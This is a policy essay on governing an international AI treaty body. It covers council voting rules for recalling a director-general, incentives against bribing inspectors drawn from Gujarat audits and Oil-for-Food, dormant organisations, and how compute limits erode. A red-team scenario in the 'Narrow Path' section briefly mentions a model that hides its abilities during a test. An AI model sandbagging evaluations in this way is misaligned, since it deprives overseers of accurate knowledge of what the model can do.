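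The members' terms ran out one after another. On 10 December 2019 two of the last three members left, and the court could no longer hear new appeals. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

A first ruling can't take effect while an appeal is pending, so when the appeals court has no judges, a government that loses can block the ruling by appealing and carry on as before. Indonesia did this in 2022 after losing a case about its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States did it in 2023 after losing one about steel tariffs. The European Union, China and others set up their own arbitration system for appeals in 2020, but it covers only disputes between governments that have joined.

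The WTO's founders removed the losing country's veto over rulings but left the appointment of judges open to a veto, which was enough to undo the protection. Repairing the damage also requires consensus, and Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds no reported movement on reforming dispute settlement since December 2024.

Random selection didn't help, because the United States blocked new appointments to the pool. An AI treaty that drew its inspectors by lot would have the same weakness if one government could block appointments to its pool.

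### Recalling a director under MIRI's drafts

MIRI's book draft requires a two-thirds majority of its fifteen-member council to appoint or recall the director-general. The draft doesn't specify whether this means two-thirds of all members or of those present, and ten members make a quorum. The table counts abstentions as votes against.

| Members present | Votes needed, two-thirds of all 15 | Opponents in the room who can block | Votes needed, two-thirds of those present | Opponents in the room who can block |
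|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 13 | 10 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 10 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 or fewer | No meeting | – | No meeting | – |

At a full meeting, six states can keep a bad director in office under either rule. The five permanent members of the Security Council would need one other state to do this. Six states can also protect the director by not attending, since the other nine are too few to hold a meeting.

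The two voting rules give different results when members are absent. If a recall needs two-thirds of all members, each absence helps the director. When only ten members of a council of fifteen attend, all ten must vote for the recall, so a single captured delegate can prevent it. If it needs two-thirds of those present, seven states can dismiss a good or bad director at the same meeting, although they are less than half of the council.

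Under the rule used to remove Bustani, abstentions don't count. If all fifteen members attended and twelve abstained, two votes to one would be enough for dismissal.

A better rule would separate suspension from dismissal. Eight of the fifteen members could suspend the director-general's emergency powers at once, for perhaps 60 days, while an independent panel heard the charges. Dismissal would then need ten votes and a finding of misconduct or incapacity. This would give a director in Bustani's position a hearing, and a corrupt director couldn't keep changing the limits on training during it.

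Under the paper's draft, the United States and China can each veto the recall of a director-general whom the other wants to remove. Suppose each council member votes to recall a bad director 70 percent of the time and a good one 30 percent of the time, independently of the others.

| | Chance of recalling a bad director | Chance of recalling a good director |
|---|---|---|
| Council of 15, ten votes needed | 72% | 0.4% |
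| Council of two, both votes needed | 49% | 9% |

The larger council does better on both counts, though real delegates often vote in blocs, which would reduce its advantage. The two-member council's vetoes do limit the harm a bad director-general could do. A director-general who worked for China could still waste time or hide information, but couldn't force new rules on the United States.

### When nobody can agree on a director

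A vacancy would be a more serious problem for the two-member council. Suppose the director-general's term ends, and the United States and China reject all of each other's candidates. Article III has no rule for an acting director, so the post stays empty until one side gives way.

If the director-general's post were vacant, American and Chinese inspectors could still approve training runs, and the technical staff could still order a pause. But only the director-general can change the training limits in an emergency, and the staff's proposals for new technical definitions go through the same office. If a new technique made small training runs dangerous, nobody could lower the limit until the two governments agreed to do it themselves.

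A government that likes the current limits might therefore prefer to leave the office vacant. The United States benefited similarly from the empty seats on the WTO's appeals court. The fifteen-member council has a milder version of the problem, since six states can block an appointment and Article III of the book's draft has no rule for an acting director either.

If the two governments cannot agree on a new director-general, a deputy could take over, provided both governments had approved the deputy in advance, while they were still on good terms. Letting the old director-general stay until a new one takes over would be simpler, but whichever government liked the old one would then have no reason to agree on a successor.

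A lottery could fill the post if both remedies failed. Each government would name three candidates and strike one name from the other's list. If they still disagreed after 30 days, they would draw one of the remaining four names. Neither government could keep the post empty, and each would want to nominate people the other could tolerate, since the other would strike the candidate it liked least. But each would still face an even chance of getting the other's candidate, and either might find that risk unacceptable in a treaty about superintelligence.

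### One term or two

Both MIRI drafts, like the OPCW's treaty, let a director-general serve two four-year terms. Renewable terms let members reward good work and replace a poor director without having to dismiss them. They also give the director a reason to please whoever controls the second term.

In 1996 fourteen members of the Security Council supported a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali as secretary-general, but the United States vetoed it. Under the paper's draft, either the United States or China could likewise block a second term for a director-general whose staff had embarrassed it, while under the book's draft six states would have to join to block one.

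Whether renewal improves the quality of directors depends on what the council rewards. Suppose one appointment in five turns out badly. With single terms, the organisation has a bad director 20 percent of the time, however long the terms are. Now suppose it uses four-year terms that can be renewed once:

- If the council renews 90 percent of good directors and 25 percent of bad ones, it has a bad director about 14 percent of the time.
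- If it prefers pliable directors, and renews 50 percent of good ones and 90 percent of bad ones, the figure rises to about 24 percent.

The second case is more likely where the states under inspection decide whether to renew the director's term, as they would in a council of two. The harm is greater than this suggests, because a good director who wants a second term may behave like a bad one in the last year of the first term.

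Chang's case persuaded many trade lawyers that judges shouldn't need reappointment. The European Court of Human Rights had already replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms in 2010 to make its judges more independent. For the head of an AI body, a single term of six or seven years would probably be better than two of four, provided that members had a workable way to remove a director who was plainly corrupt or incompetent. Otherwise, they would have to keep a bad director for longer.

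Limiting officials to a single term wouldn't stop them from wanting another job. Grossi is running for UN secretary-general and has stayed in charge of the IAEA during the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. He needs all five permanent members of the Security Council to accept him, and they disagree sharply about Iran. Whether or not his candidacy has affected his work, every side has reason to suspect that it might. A one-term limit at the IAEA would not have changed that, because he is seeking a different job.

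## What limits bribery and capture?

Companies and governments can offer officials cash or better jobs, and the prospect of a job can sway an official who would refuse cash. A company hiding a training run worth billions of dollars could make an inspector rich for a tiny fraction of that sum. Economists have calculated what it takes to make an official refuse such offers, and researchers have tested some remedies on real auditors.

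### Making dismissal expensive

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that dismissal would hurt. The calculation, which Olken (2017) sets out in *Corruption Lecture*, needs three quantities:

- *b* is the bribe.
- *p* is the chance of detection, which leads to dismissal.
- *S* is the stake, or how much more the official would earn by keeping the job than by losing it.

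Suppose a company offers an inspector $5 million to overlook an illegal training run, and the chance of detection is 10 percent. If the inspector can keep the money even after detection, accepting brings in $5 million for certain and costs a tenth of *S* on average. Refusing is the better choice only if:

*S* ≥ *b* / *p* = $5 million / 0.1 = $50 million

If the authorities confiscate any bribe they detect, the inspector keeps it only 90 percent of the time, so the condition becomes *S* ≥ *b* × (1 − *p*) / *p*, or at least $45 million.

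| Chance of detection | Stake needed if the inspector keeps the bribe | Stake needed if the authorities confiscate it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 million | $45 million |
| 25% | $20 million | $15 million |
| 50% | $10 million | $5 million |
| 90% | $5.6 million | $0.6 million |

No international organisation will pay inspectors enough to give them the $50 million stake in the first row. Over a 20-year career, that would mean paying them $2.5 million a year more than they could earn in their next best job. For an AI inspector the stake could be negative, because someone who understands the most advanced models can often earn far more at an AI company. A dismissed inspector could then end up earning more, unless they were also imprisoned or banned from the industry.

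Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the cost of high pay by charging officials a fee when they start the job. Olken points out that the employer would then be tempted to dismiss honest officials and keep the fee. A pension that officials lose only if an independent court finds them corrupt would reduce that risk.

The chance of detection also depends on an official's colleagues. In a simple version of Olken's model, that chance equals the share of colleagues who are honest. An official then needs a stake of about $0.6 million to refuse the $5 million bribe if a tenth of colleagues are corrupt, but $45 million if nine-tenths are. Salaries that prevent bribery in a mostly honest agency can therefore fail to reduce it in a mostly corrupt one, so an AI body should be especially strict in its first years.

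The evidence on pay is mixed, but higher pay seems to help when officials face some risk of detection and to do little otherwise. *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) describes a crackdown on corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires. Prices paid for basic supplies fell by 15 percent in nine months, then settled about 10 percent below their old level. Better-paid purchasing officers got lower prices only in the later phase, when auditing had eased but not stopped.

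The hope of another term can also give officials something to lose by being corrupt. Olken and Pande report that among Brazilian mayors, the share of federal money stolen was 27 percent lower where the mayor could run again. This is an argument against limiting a director-general to a single term. But mayors answer to voters, who lose from the theft, whereas some of the states that would reappoint a director-general may have something to hide.

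### Rewarding inspectors who report

In 1986 the economist Jean Tirole modelled an owner who hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the worker, which he can hide but not forge, so the worker may pay him to hide it. The owner can prevent this by offering the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it.

If a company would pay $5 million to hide a violation, a slightly larger reward for proving it would outbid the bribe. The AI body would pay this reward only when it had caught someone, instead of giving every inspector a $50 million stake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission similarly rewards whistleblowers, who can receive 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in large cases.

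Tirole's solution depends on evidence that nobody can forge. An inspector who could alter a data centre's records might frame an innocent company to collect the reward, or demand money for not framing it. An AI body should therefore reward inspectors only for evidence that a second team has confirmed. It would also need to raise the reward whenever it raised the penalty, since a company facing a $50 million fine would pay an inspector up to ten times as much to stay silent as one facing a $5 million fine.

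### What it costs to buy several inspectors

The first formula also gives the lowest bribe an inspector should accept, which is *p* × *S*. An inspector with a $2 million stake and a 10 percent chance of being caught should want at least $200,000.

If a company needs approval from two independent inspectors, it has to bribe both, and each bribe has to be larger because an investigator who catches one inspector will probably find the other. The chance of detection rises to 19 percent, so each inspector should want $380,000. The total is $760,000, almost four times the bribe needed when only one inspector must approve. Bribing three inspectors would cost about $1.6 million.

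An AI company could easily afford that. Its greater obstacle is the chance that an inspector will refuse the bribe and report it. If 30 percent of inspectors would do so whatever the amount, the company has a 70 percent chance of corrupting one inspector, a 49 percent chance of corrupting both of two and a 17 percent chance of corrupting all of five. These figures assume that the inspectors don't share a boss who can order them all to approve. The American and Chinese inspectors in MIRI's newer draft meet that condition, at least while their governments remain rivals.

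Extra approvals also give dishonest officials more chances to extort money from honest companies. Olken and Pande explain that when a company needs permits from two officials who set their bribes separately, it pays more in total than it would to a single official. If either official can issue the permit, they compete by asking for smaller bribes. This competition protects honest companies, but it lets dishonest ones look for the most lenient inspector.

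### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to look for lenient inspectors too. Heavily polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, less than most auditors would have spent to take the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

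1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

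To judge the old system, the engineers also repeated some readings at plants outside the scheme. Auditors there had reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

The new rules cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came largely from better incentives rather than more honest hires.

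The plants also cut their pollution by 28 percent, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Honest reports changed behaviour only where a serious penalty was likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was up to 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

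Duflo and colleagues introduced the rules as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They also warn that the engineers might collude with auditors if the system ran for longer. Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that neither the auditors nor the regulator can choose who audits whom.

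### Audits of Indonesian roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4 percent of such projects. In some randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain.

To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, checked local prices and asked villagers what they had earned. They then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Making an audit certain cut the missing share of reported spending from about 28 to 19 percent.

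Much of the theft continued because an audit seldom led to punishment. The auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but most were paperwork faults, such as missing receipts, that didn't prove theft. Some officials also switched to favours that the auditors didn't examine. Audits made a project head's relatives about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

Olken also tested whether villagers could monitor the officials. Invitations to public meetings and anonymous comment forms had little effect on average. The forms reduced theft only when schools handed them out, because village leaders otherwise steered the forms towards their supporters. Villagers were better at noticing inflated prices than missing materials, but officials stole mostly by billing for materials that never arrived.

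### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat experiment applies most directly to AI companies. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did. The government could instead collect a fee from every company, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat part of their work. There are probably too few qualified auditors for this to work as well as it did in Gujarat, and many of them will have worked for the companies they would audit.

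Applying the same rules to states is harder. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but nobody can impose a comparable penalty on the United States or China. A government can also threaten an inspector's family, or promise the inspector a promotion that no auditor would record as a bribe.

Random assignment fails if the state under inspection can reject as many inspectors as it likes. Suppose five inspectors in a pool of 20 would go easy on the state. A random draw picks one of them 25 percent of the time, but a state with unlimited rejections can keep rejecting inspectors until one of the five is drawn. If it can strike only two names from the pool before the draw, the chance is at most 28 percent. A treaty could therefore let states object to a few inspectors without letting them choose their inspectors.

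Re-inspection works only if the evidence lasts. A second team can count chips a week later, much as the engineers remeasured a chimney, but it can't observe a training run that has already finished, so the data centre would have to keep records that nobody can alter. The Indonesian results also suggest that cheats will move to whatever inspectors don't check. If inspectors counted chips carefully and paid little attention to research, developers might put more effort into making algorithms more efficient.

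### The Oil-for-Food Programme

From 1996 to 2003 the UN let Iraq, which was under sanctions, sell oil and spend the proceeds on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The money went through a UN-controlled account. UN News' *No single nation can match UN; credibility must be restored, says Volcker* (2005) puts the programme at $64 billion.

The Iraqi government chose its own customers and suppliers, and demanded secret payments from many of them. An inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, later traced these payments. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, it found that 139 of the 248 companies that bought oil had paid $228.8 million in surcharges, and that 2,253 of the 3,614 suppliers had paid $1.55 billion in kickbacks.

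Inspectors from a private company, Saybolt, checked the oil as it left Iraq. Probe International (2005) reports an allegation by US Senate investigators that one inspector took $105,819 over two illicit shipments in 2001. The sum was only about 2 percent of the value of the smuggled oil. The ship's captain alerted the authorities. Trafigura, the trading company that sold the oil, later pleaded guilty to lying about the oil's origin and agreed to pay nearly $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Firm Pleads Guilty to Iraq Oil-for-Food Violations*. In its defence, Saybolt told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that irregularities were few and that its monitoring equipment was often defective or missing.

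The inquiry also accused Benon Sevan, the head of the programme. The Washington Times (2005) reports that he received $160,000 in questionable payments while seeking contracts for a small oil trader. He has denied taking bribes.

The missing safeguard was separate funding for the auditors. The UN's internal auditors depended on Sevan's office for money to examine his programme, so the person with the most to fear from an audit could influence how much auditing took place.

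Better auditing would have missed most of Iraq's illicit income, because the inspectors' mandate covered only oil and goods within the programme. The inquiry's summary on ReliefWeb estimates that Iraq earned $10.99 billion by smuggling oil outside the programme, about six times the $1.8 billion it got by manipulating the programme. Several governments on the Security Council knew that Iraq was selling oil to its neighbours and tolerated it. An AI body whose inspectors could visit only declared data centres would likewise miss activity at undeclared ones.

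### The Doing Business rankings

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments cared a lot about their rank. In 2017 the Bank was asking its members for more capital, and China, its third-largest shareholder, was unhappy with its rank.

WilmerHale, a law firm hired by the World Bank to investigate, reported in 2021 that a draft ranking had put China in 85th place, down from 78th a year earlier. It found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and aides to the Bank's president had pressed the team to look for changes. The team altered some of China's data, and the Bank published the ranking with China in 78th place. Georgieva rejected the findings about her. By then she ran the International Monetary Fund, whose board reviewed the case and kept her in the post. WilmerHale also found improper changes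 to the data for Saudi Arabia, Azerbaijan and the United Arab Emirates in a later edition. The Bank ended the rankings in September 2021.

The investigators didn't find that China had bribed anyone, so the pay model would not have prevented this. High pay might have made it worse, because if a manager can dismiss staff for refusing to falsify a number, the best-paid staff have the most to lose.

The Bank needed to separate the people who compiled the data from the managers who were raising money from the countries being ranked. Staff also needed a safe way to complain, since several told the investigators that they had feared retaliation. The director-general of an AI body would have a similar conflict of interest when asking the United States or China for a larger budget while the body was inspecting that country. Fixing the inspection budget for several years at a time, and letting inspectors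 send findings straight to the council, would reduce this conflict.

### Staff immunity

National courts can't try UN staff for what they say or do in their official capacity. The most senior officials have the wider immunity of diplomats. These rules come from a 1946 convention, and many other international organisations have similar ones. Without such immunity, a government could arrest an inspector on false charges just before an awkward report came out.

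Immunity complicates prosecuting officials for bribery, even though taking a bribe is hardly an official duty. A court may have to decide which acts were official, and the organisation can refuse to hand over its files. Under the UN convention on privileges and immunities, the secretary-general must waive immunity when it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The decision therefore rests with the suspect's employer, which may prefer to avoid a scandal.

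Prosecutions of UN officials after Oil-for-Food had mixed results. In August 2005 Kofi Annan, then secretary-general, waived the immunity of Alexander Yakovlev, a UN purchasing officer, who pleaded guilty in New York the same day. American prosecutors charged Sevan in 2007, but he had already gone home to Cyprus, which didn't extradite him. Waiving immunity achieves little if the suspect has reached a country that won't hand them over.

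An AI treaty could let an independent panel decide whether to waive an official's immunity, and waive it by default if the panel doesn't decide within 30 days. The default should not apply to charges brought by the state under inspection, because that state could invent a charge and then stall the panel. Members could also promise to prosecute or extradite their own nationals for taking bribes.

### "A Narrow Path" and Chinese regulators

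*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, would ban the development of superintelligence for 20 years. It relies on politically independent national regulators to license large models. These regulators could also stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

A red-team exercise, a deliberate search for a plan's weaknesses, tested this against Chinese politics. In the scenario, China signs the treaty and its regulators follow it at first. Then a favoured laboratory, backed by local officials who want growth and prestige, asks for small concessions. The regulators let it under-report one training run, then accept a test in which a model hides its abilities. Eventually the laboratory is close to superintelligence, and the regulators either don't know or are helping to conceal it.

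This scenario assumes that Chinese regulators can't resist pressure from the government or industry, that local officials will put growth ahead of national rules, and that a company's own safety staff won't stop the company. Some evidence supports the second assumption. After China launched a campaign against air pollution in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors. They stopped only when Beijing bypassed them by sending its own inspectors.

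The evidence on China's regulators is more ambiguous. In 2020 they halted the stock market launch of Ant Group, a financial technology company, after its founder had criticised financial regulation. This suggests that the regulators follow the country's leaders, but it also shows that those leaders can stop a very powerful company when they want to. The regulators' lack of independence might even help if China's leaders wanted the treaty to work, and an independent regulator could hardly stop them if they wanted to cheat.

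The proposed remedy is to give up on independence and ask for competence and transparency instead, as in China's civil nuclear industry, where the IAEA inspects some sites alongside Chinese agencies. But as a recognised nuclear power, China chooses which civilian sites to offer for inspection, so this precedent doesn't show that it would admit inspectors to a laboratory it wanted to hide.

The scenario also lacks an American counterpart for comparison. American regulators face pressure from companies and presidents too, and one conclusion of the red-team exercise itself was that the United States and its leading laboratories may be the bigger obstacle at present. Foreign inspectors would be useful in both countries because neither a provincial governor nor a senator could threaten their careers.

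### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it prevents | Evidence | How a state could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate funding | Inspectors who depend on those they inspect | Part of the Gujarat package, missing in Oil-for-Food | Cut or delay the whole budget |
| Random assignment | Choosing a lenient inspector | Part of the Gujarat package | Reject honest inspectors, or fill the pool with its own |
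| Re-inspection | False or careless reports | Part of the Gujarat package | Destroy the evidence, or corrupt the second team |
| Rival inspectors | Buying a single official | Mostly theory | Make a deal with the rival government |
| Protected whistleblowers | Cheating that inspectors can't see, and pressure from managers | The tanker captain in Iraq, but weak results in Indonesia | Threaten their families |
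| Publication | Burying a finding | A large fall in theft from Ugandan schools | Claim that the details are secret |

Most of these safeguards work poorly alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay without re-inspection would give auditors more money for the same false reports. Re-inspection without random assignment would also be weak, because auditors known for leniency would still attract customers. If an AI body could afford only two safeguards at first, random assignment and re-inspection would probably be the best choice, provided states couldn't choose who did the second check.

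Inspectors from rival governments are the most promising addition for the United States and China, because each government would want to catch the other cheating. They would be least useful if both governments decided to cheat, perhaps by quietly raising the limits for their own companies. Other members would then depend on whistleblowers and published records.

The UN adopted a policy to protect whistleblowers in December 2005, after the Oil-for-Food scandal. A policy like this can save someone's job at the organisation, but it can't protect an engineer in a Chinese or American military laboratory. An AI treaty would need to offer these engineers asylum, enough money to start again, and a way to report directly to a foreign government.

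Publication is a less expensive way to limit bribery and capture. Olken and Pande describe a survey in Uganda which found that 87 percent of a government grant for schools never reached them. After the results became public, the missing share fell below 20 percent, although other changes to the grants may have contributed. An AI body could publish the date of each inspection, who carried it out, whether the two teams agreed and how long the council took to respond. It would have to withhold details of dangerous training methods, since these would help others to copy them.

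## What keeps an agreement working under incompetent or deadlocked management?

Random assignment, re-inspection and publication make officials harder to bribe, but they do little about an honest inspector who doesn't understand the work or a council that can't agree. Both problems are common enough in international organisations that the designers of an AI body should expect them.

### How often organisations stop working

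Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, followed 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all with a secretariat and the aim of free trade among their members. Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of such bodies left it out or listed it as inactive. For the rest, she compared trade among members with the amount predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and ties such as a shared language. She classed an organisation as alive if it met and its members traded at least as much as predicted, and as a "zombie" if it kept going but they traded less.

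About 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. The death rate looks higher over a longer period. *Death of international organizations*, by Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist.

One absent official can stop an organisation. The Arab Maghreb Union, a trade body in North Africa, stopped meeting in 1994 because Libya refused to take its turn as president. Algeria tried to revive it with a summit in 2001, which collapsed when Morocco's foreign minister stayed away. The members didn't meet in full again until 2012.

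If an organisation responsible for inspecting data centres stopped doing its job but stayed open, that might be worse than if it had closed, because governments would assume that somebody was still checking the data centres.

Gray's measure is rough. A trade body might look alive because its members trade heavily, even if they would have done so without it, or look like a zombie because of a war it couldn't prevent. Some zombies are useful in other ways. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but built a respected peacekeeping force. In a later policy brief, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) points out that a dormant organisation can preserve legal authority and contacts at low cost until governments need them again. The body that had coordinated American aid to Europe after the Second World War lost its purpose in the late 1950s but kept meeting,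 and its members turned it into the OECD in 1961.

Dormancy would be more dangerous for an AI body than for a trade organisation. After ten inactive years, a trade organisation can resume roughly where it left off, but an AI inspectorate would find thousands of chips it had never counted.

### Independence on paper and in practice

Gray found that organisations were more often alive if their staff had real authority and worked in a city where people wanted to live. She measured a city's appeal by the hardship pay the US State Department gives its employees there. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, when the country was fairly prosperous, and struggled to recruit senior staff after conditions there got worse. An AI body would already have to compete with AI companies for experts, and an unattractive location would make recruiting them even harder.

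These are correlations, and they come only from economic organisations. But a study of a very different group also found that staff authority mattered. Lall (2017), in *Beyond Institutional Design*, compared 53 organisations that five donor governments had rated for results, value for money and openness to the people they serve. He measured each organisation's independence from its member states in two ways:

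- **In practice:** he asked the head of each organisation whether the staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and set the agenda, and whether members really decided by majority vote. He also checked the accounts for money that didn't come from governments.
- **On paper:** he looked for the same features in the organisation's founding documents and rules.

Measures of independence on paper and in practice had a correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match. Independence in practice was associated with better ratings in five of Lall's six statistical models, while independence on paper was not associated with better ratings in any of them.

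Lall's later book, *Making International Institutions Work* (2023), uses more data, with 293 observations of 54 institutions. In it, a one-standard-deviation increase in practical independence is associated with a rise from the middle of the performance ranking to the 74th percentile. The same increase in formal independence is associated with a rise only to the 52nd.

The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Food Programme, two UN food agencies in Rome, have similar members, mandates and staff numbers, and the founders of both intended the staff to be independent. At the FAO, committees of government delegates took over the planning and budget, and members decided almost everything by consensus, although its constitution calls for majority votes. The World Food Programme's staff kept control of its plans and, during the Cold War, got food projects approved in Cuba and Vietnam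 despite American opposition. Donors rated the World Food Programme among the best organisations and the FAO among the worst.

A majority-voting rule might not keep an AI council from deadlock. If members preferred not to outvote the United States or China, they could stop holding votes, and the council would end up with vetoes that are not in the treaty.

But the evidence doesn't show that design is futile. Lall's formal measure covers rules about who sets the agenda, how members vote and where money comes from. He didn't test whether a numerical limit or an automatic penalty survives bad management. Most of his organisations work on development, health, education, the environment or emergency aid, where an independent staff can do far less damage than the staff of a body that controls advanced AI. Governments may also give more freedom to organisations that are already doing well. Lall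 tried to separate this effect statistically but accepts that his tests can't fully settle what causes what.

Lall found that organisations that monitor compliance tended to have less independence in practice, perhaps because governments can easily see what they are doing. This is discouraging for an AI inspectorate, but the link became statistically unclear once he allowed for other factors. Organisations doing technical work tended to have more independence, and inspecting AI would be very technical.

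Gray's policy brief distinguishes organisations that lack skilled staff from organisations whose members don't want them to act. Better design can help with the first problem and can determine what happens while members disagree, but Gray warns that it can't replace members' political support.

### Rules that need little judgment

If officials are likely to be weak, it makes sense to give them easier decisions by setting numerical limits. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which avoided arguments about what counted as a "large" explosion.

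The cap still led to arguments about measurement. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it, and experts disagreed about how to calculate the size of an explosion from the shaking of the ground.

Training compute would cause similar arguments, since chips can perform operations at different levels of precision. Scher and colleagues would therefore count operations in two ways and use the higher figure. To stop companies from splitting a large cluster into small ones, their draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection, or are networked to work together. Each rule that closes a loophole also gives a weak official more to get wrong. For example, an inspector can measure the speed of a connection, but may need judgment to decide whether two groups of chips are working together.

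Discretion would let a capable official stop a small but dangerous training run that a numerical limit would allow, or approve a large and harmless one. But an incapable or captured official could approve the dangerous run or block the harmless one, and outsiders would find it hard to prove that the decision was wrong. With a numerical limit, any member with access to the records can check whether a company has broken it.

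### How a compute limit ages

A fixed compute limit gets weaker as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that it falls about sixfold.

If efficiency rises by a factor *g* each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP after *t* years can do what would have taken 10^24 × *g*^*t* FLOP when the treaty began. To hold abilities steady, the limit would have to fall to 10^24 / *g*^*t* FLOP.

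| Years since the treaty began | What 10^24 FLOP is worth, threefold | What 10^24 FLOP is worth, sixfold | Limit needed to hold abilities steady, threefold | Limit needed, sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

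At the slower rate, a legal training run after three years would be worth nine times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. At the faster, sixfold rate, it would be worth 72 times as much, and in less than four years MIRI's strict limit would be as loose as Forethought's limit of 10^27 is today.

Averages also hide sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold. A jump of that size could therefore remove about two years of a treaty's protection at once.

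If MIRI's ban on research slowed the gain to 1.5-fold a year, a run at the limit would be worth only 3.4 times as much after three years. But the simple rule would then stay useful only if officials also enforced the research ban well, which is much harder.

The treaty could instead lower the limit automatically, for example by a factor of three each year, unless the council agreed to stop. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, the effective compute of a training run at the limit would then grow 8 times over three years instead of 216 times. If the council deadlocked, the scheduled reductions would continue. If efficiency rose less than threefold a year, the limit would become stricter than necessary, and members who wanted more training would have a reason to negotiate.

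As the limit falls, however, small unmonitored clusters eventually become able to reach it. After three years at the threefold rate, the 16 H100s that the paper's draft leaves unmonitored could reach the lowered limit of 3.7 × 10^22 in 27 days. At the sixfold rate, they could reach 4.6 × 10^21 in less than four days. To keep up, the treaty would have to monitor single chips and eventually ordinary computers. A bright-line rule can therefore work under poor management for some years, but probably not for the decades that MIRI has in mind.

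### Bans defined by their outcome

Some campaigners would avoid numbers and ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome (a lawyer's take)*, an online essay from September 2025, argues that such a law would be useless because nobody could prove that a system causes extinction until it was too late to enforce anything. The law has to prohibit some earlier step, as data protection law does when it penalises a company for poor security before anyone has stolen the data.

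The essay uses nuclear controls as a model because they set precise quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. (These are amounts that the IAEA uses to plan its inspections, not legal limits on what a state may own, so the comparison is looser than it sounds.)

MIRI's drafts also define superintelligence by its outcome. The criticism doesn't defeat them, because they presume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build it.

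The essay also criticizes compute limits. It predicts that companies would find ways around them, much as multinationals legally avoid tax, and would treat fines as a business expense. It argues for thresholds based on what a system can do, such as copying itself without help, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people. These thresholds are closer to the real danger, but they require good tests, and somebody has to decide how much deception is systematic. A weak agency could enforce a compute limit more easily, even if companies found some of the gaps.

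Governments could use both a compute limit and a list of tests. Any training run above the limit would be illegal, and a smaller run would have to stop if its model passed a listed test. If the testers were incompetent, the compute limit would still apply.

### When nobody decides

A treaty can also specify what happens when officials do nothing. MIRI's two drafts have opposite defaults for medium-sized training runs. If officials don't respond, a run is eventually approved under the book's draft but refused under the paper's.

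Suppose companies apply for 1,000 training runs in a year, ten of the runs are dangerous, and officials never answer 30 percent of the applications. If silence means approval, about three dangerous runs go ahead unchecked. Treating silence as refusal would stop those three but also block about 297 harmless runs. Refusal is the better default if a dangerous run would do more than 99 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

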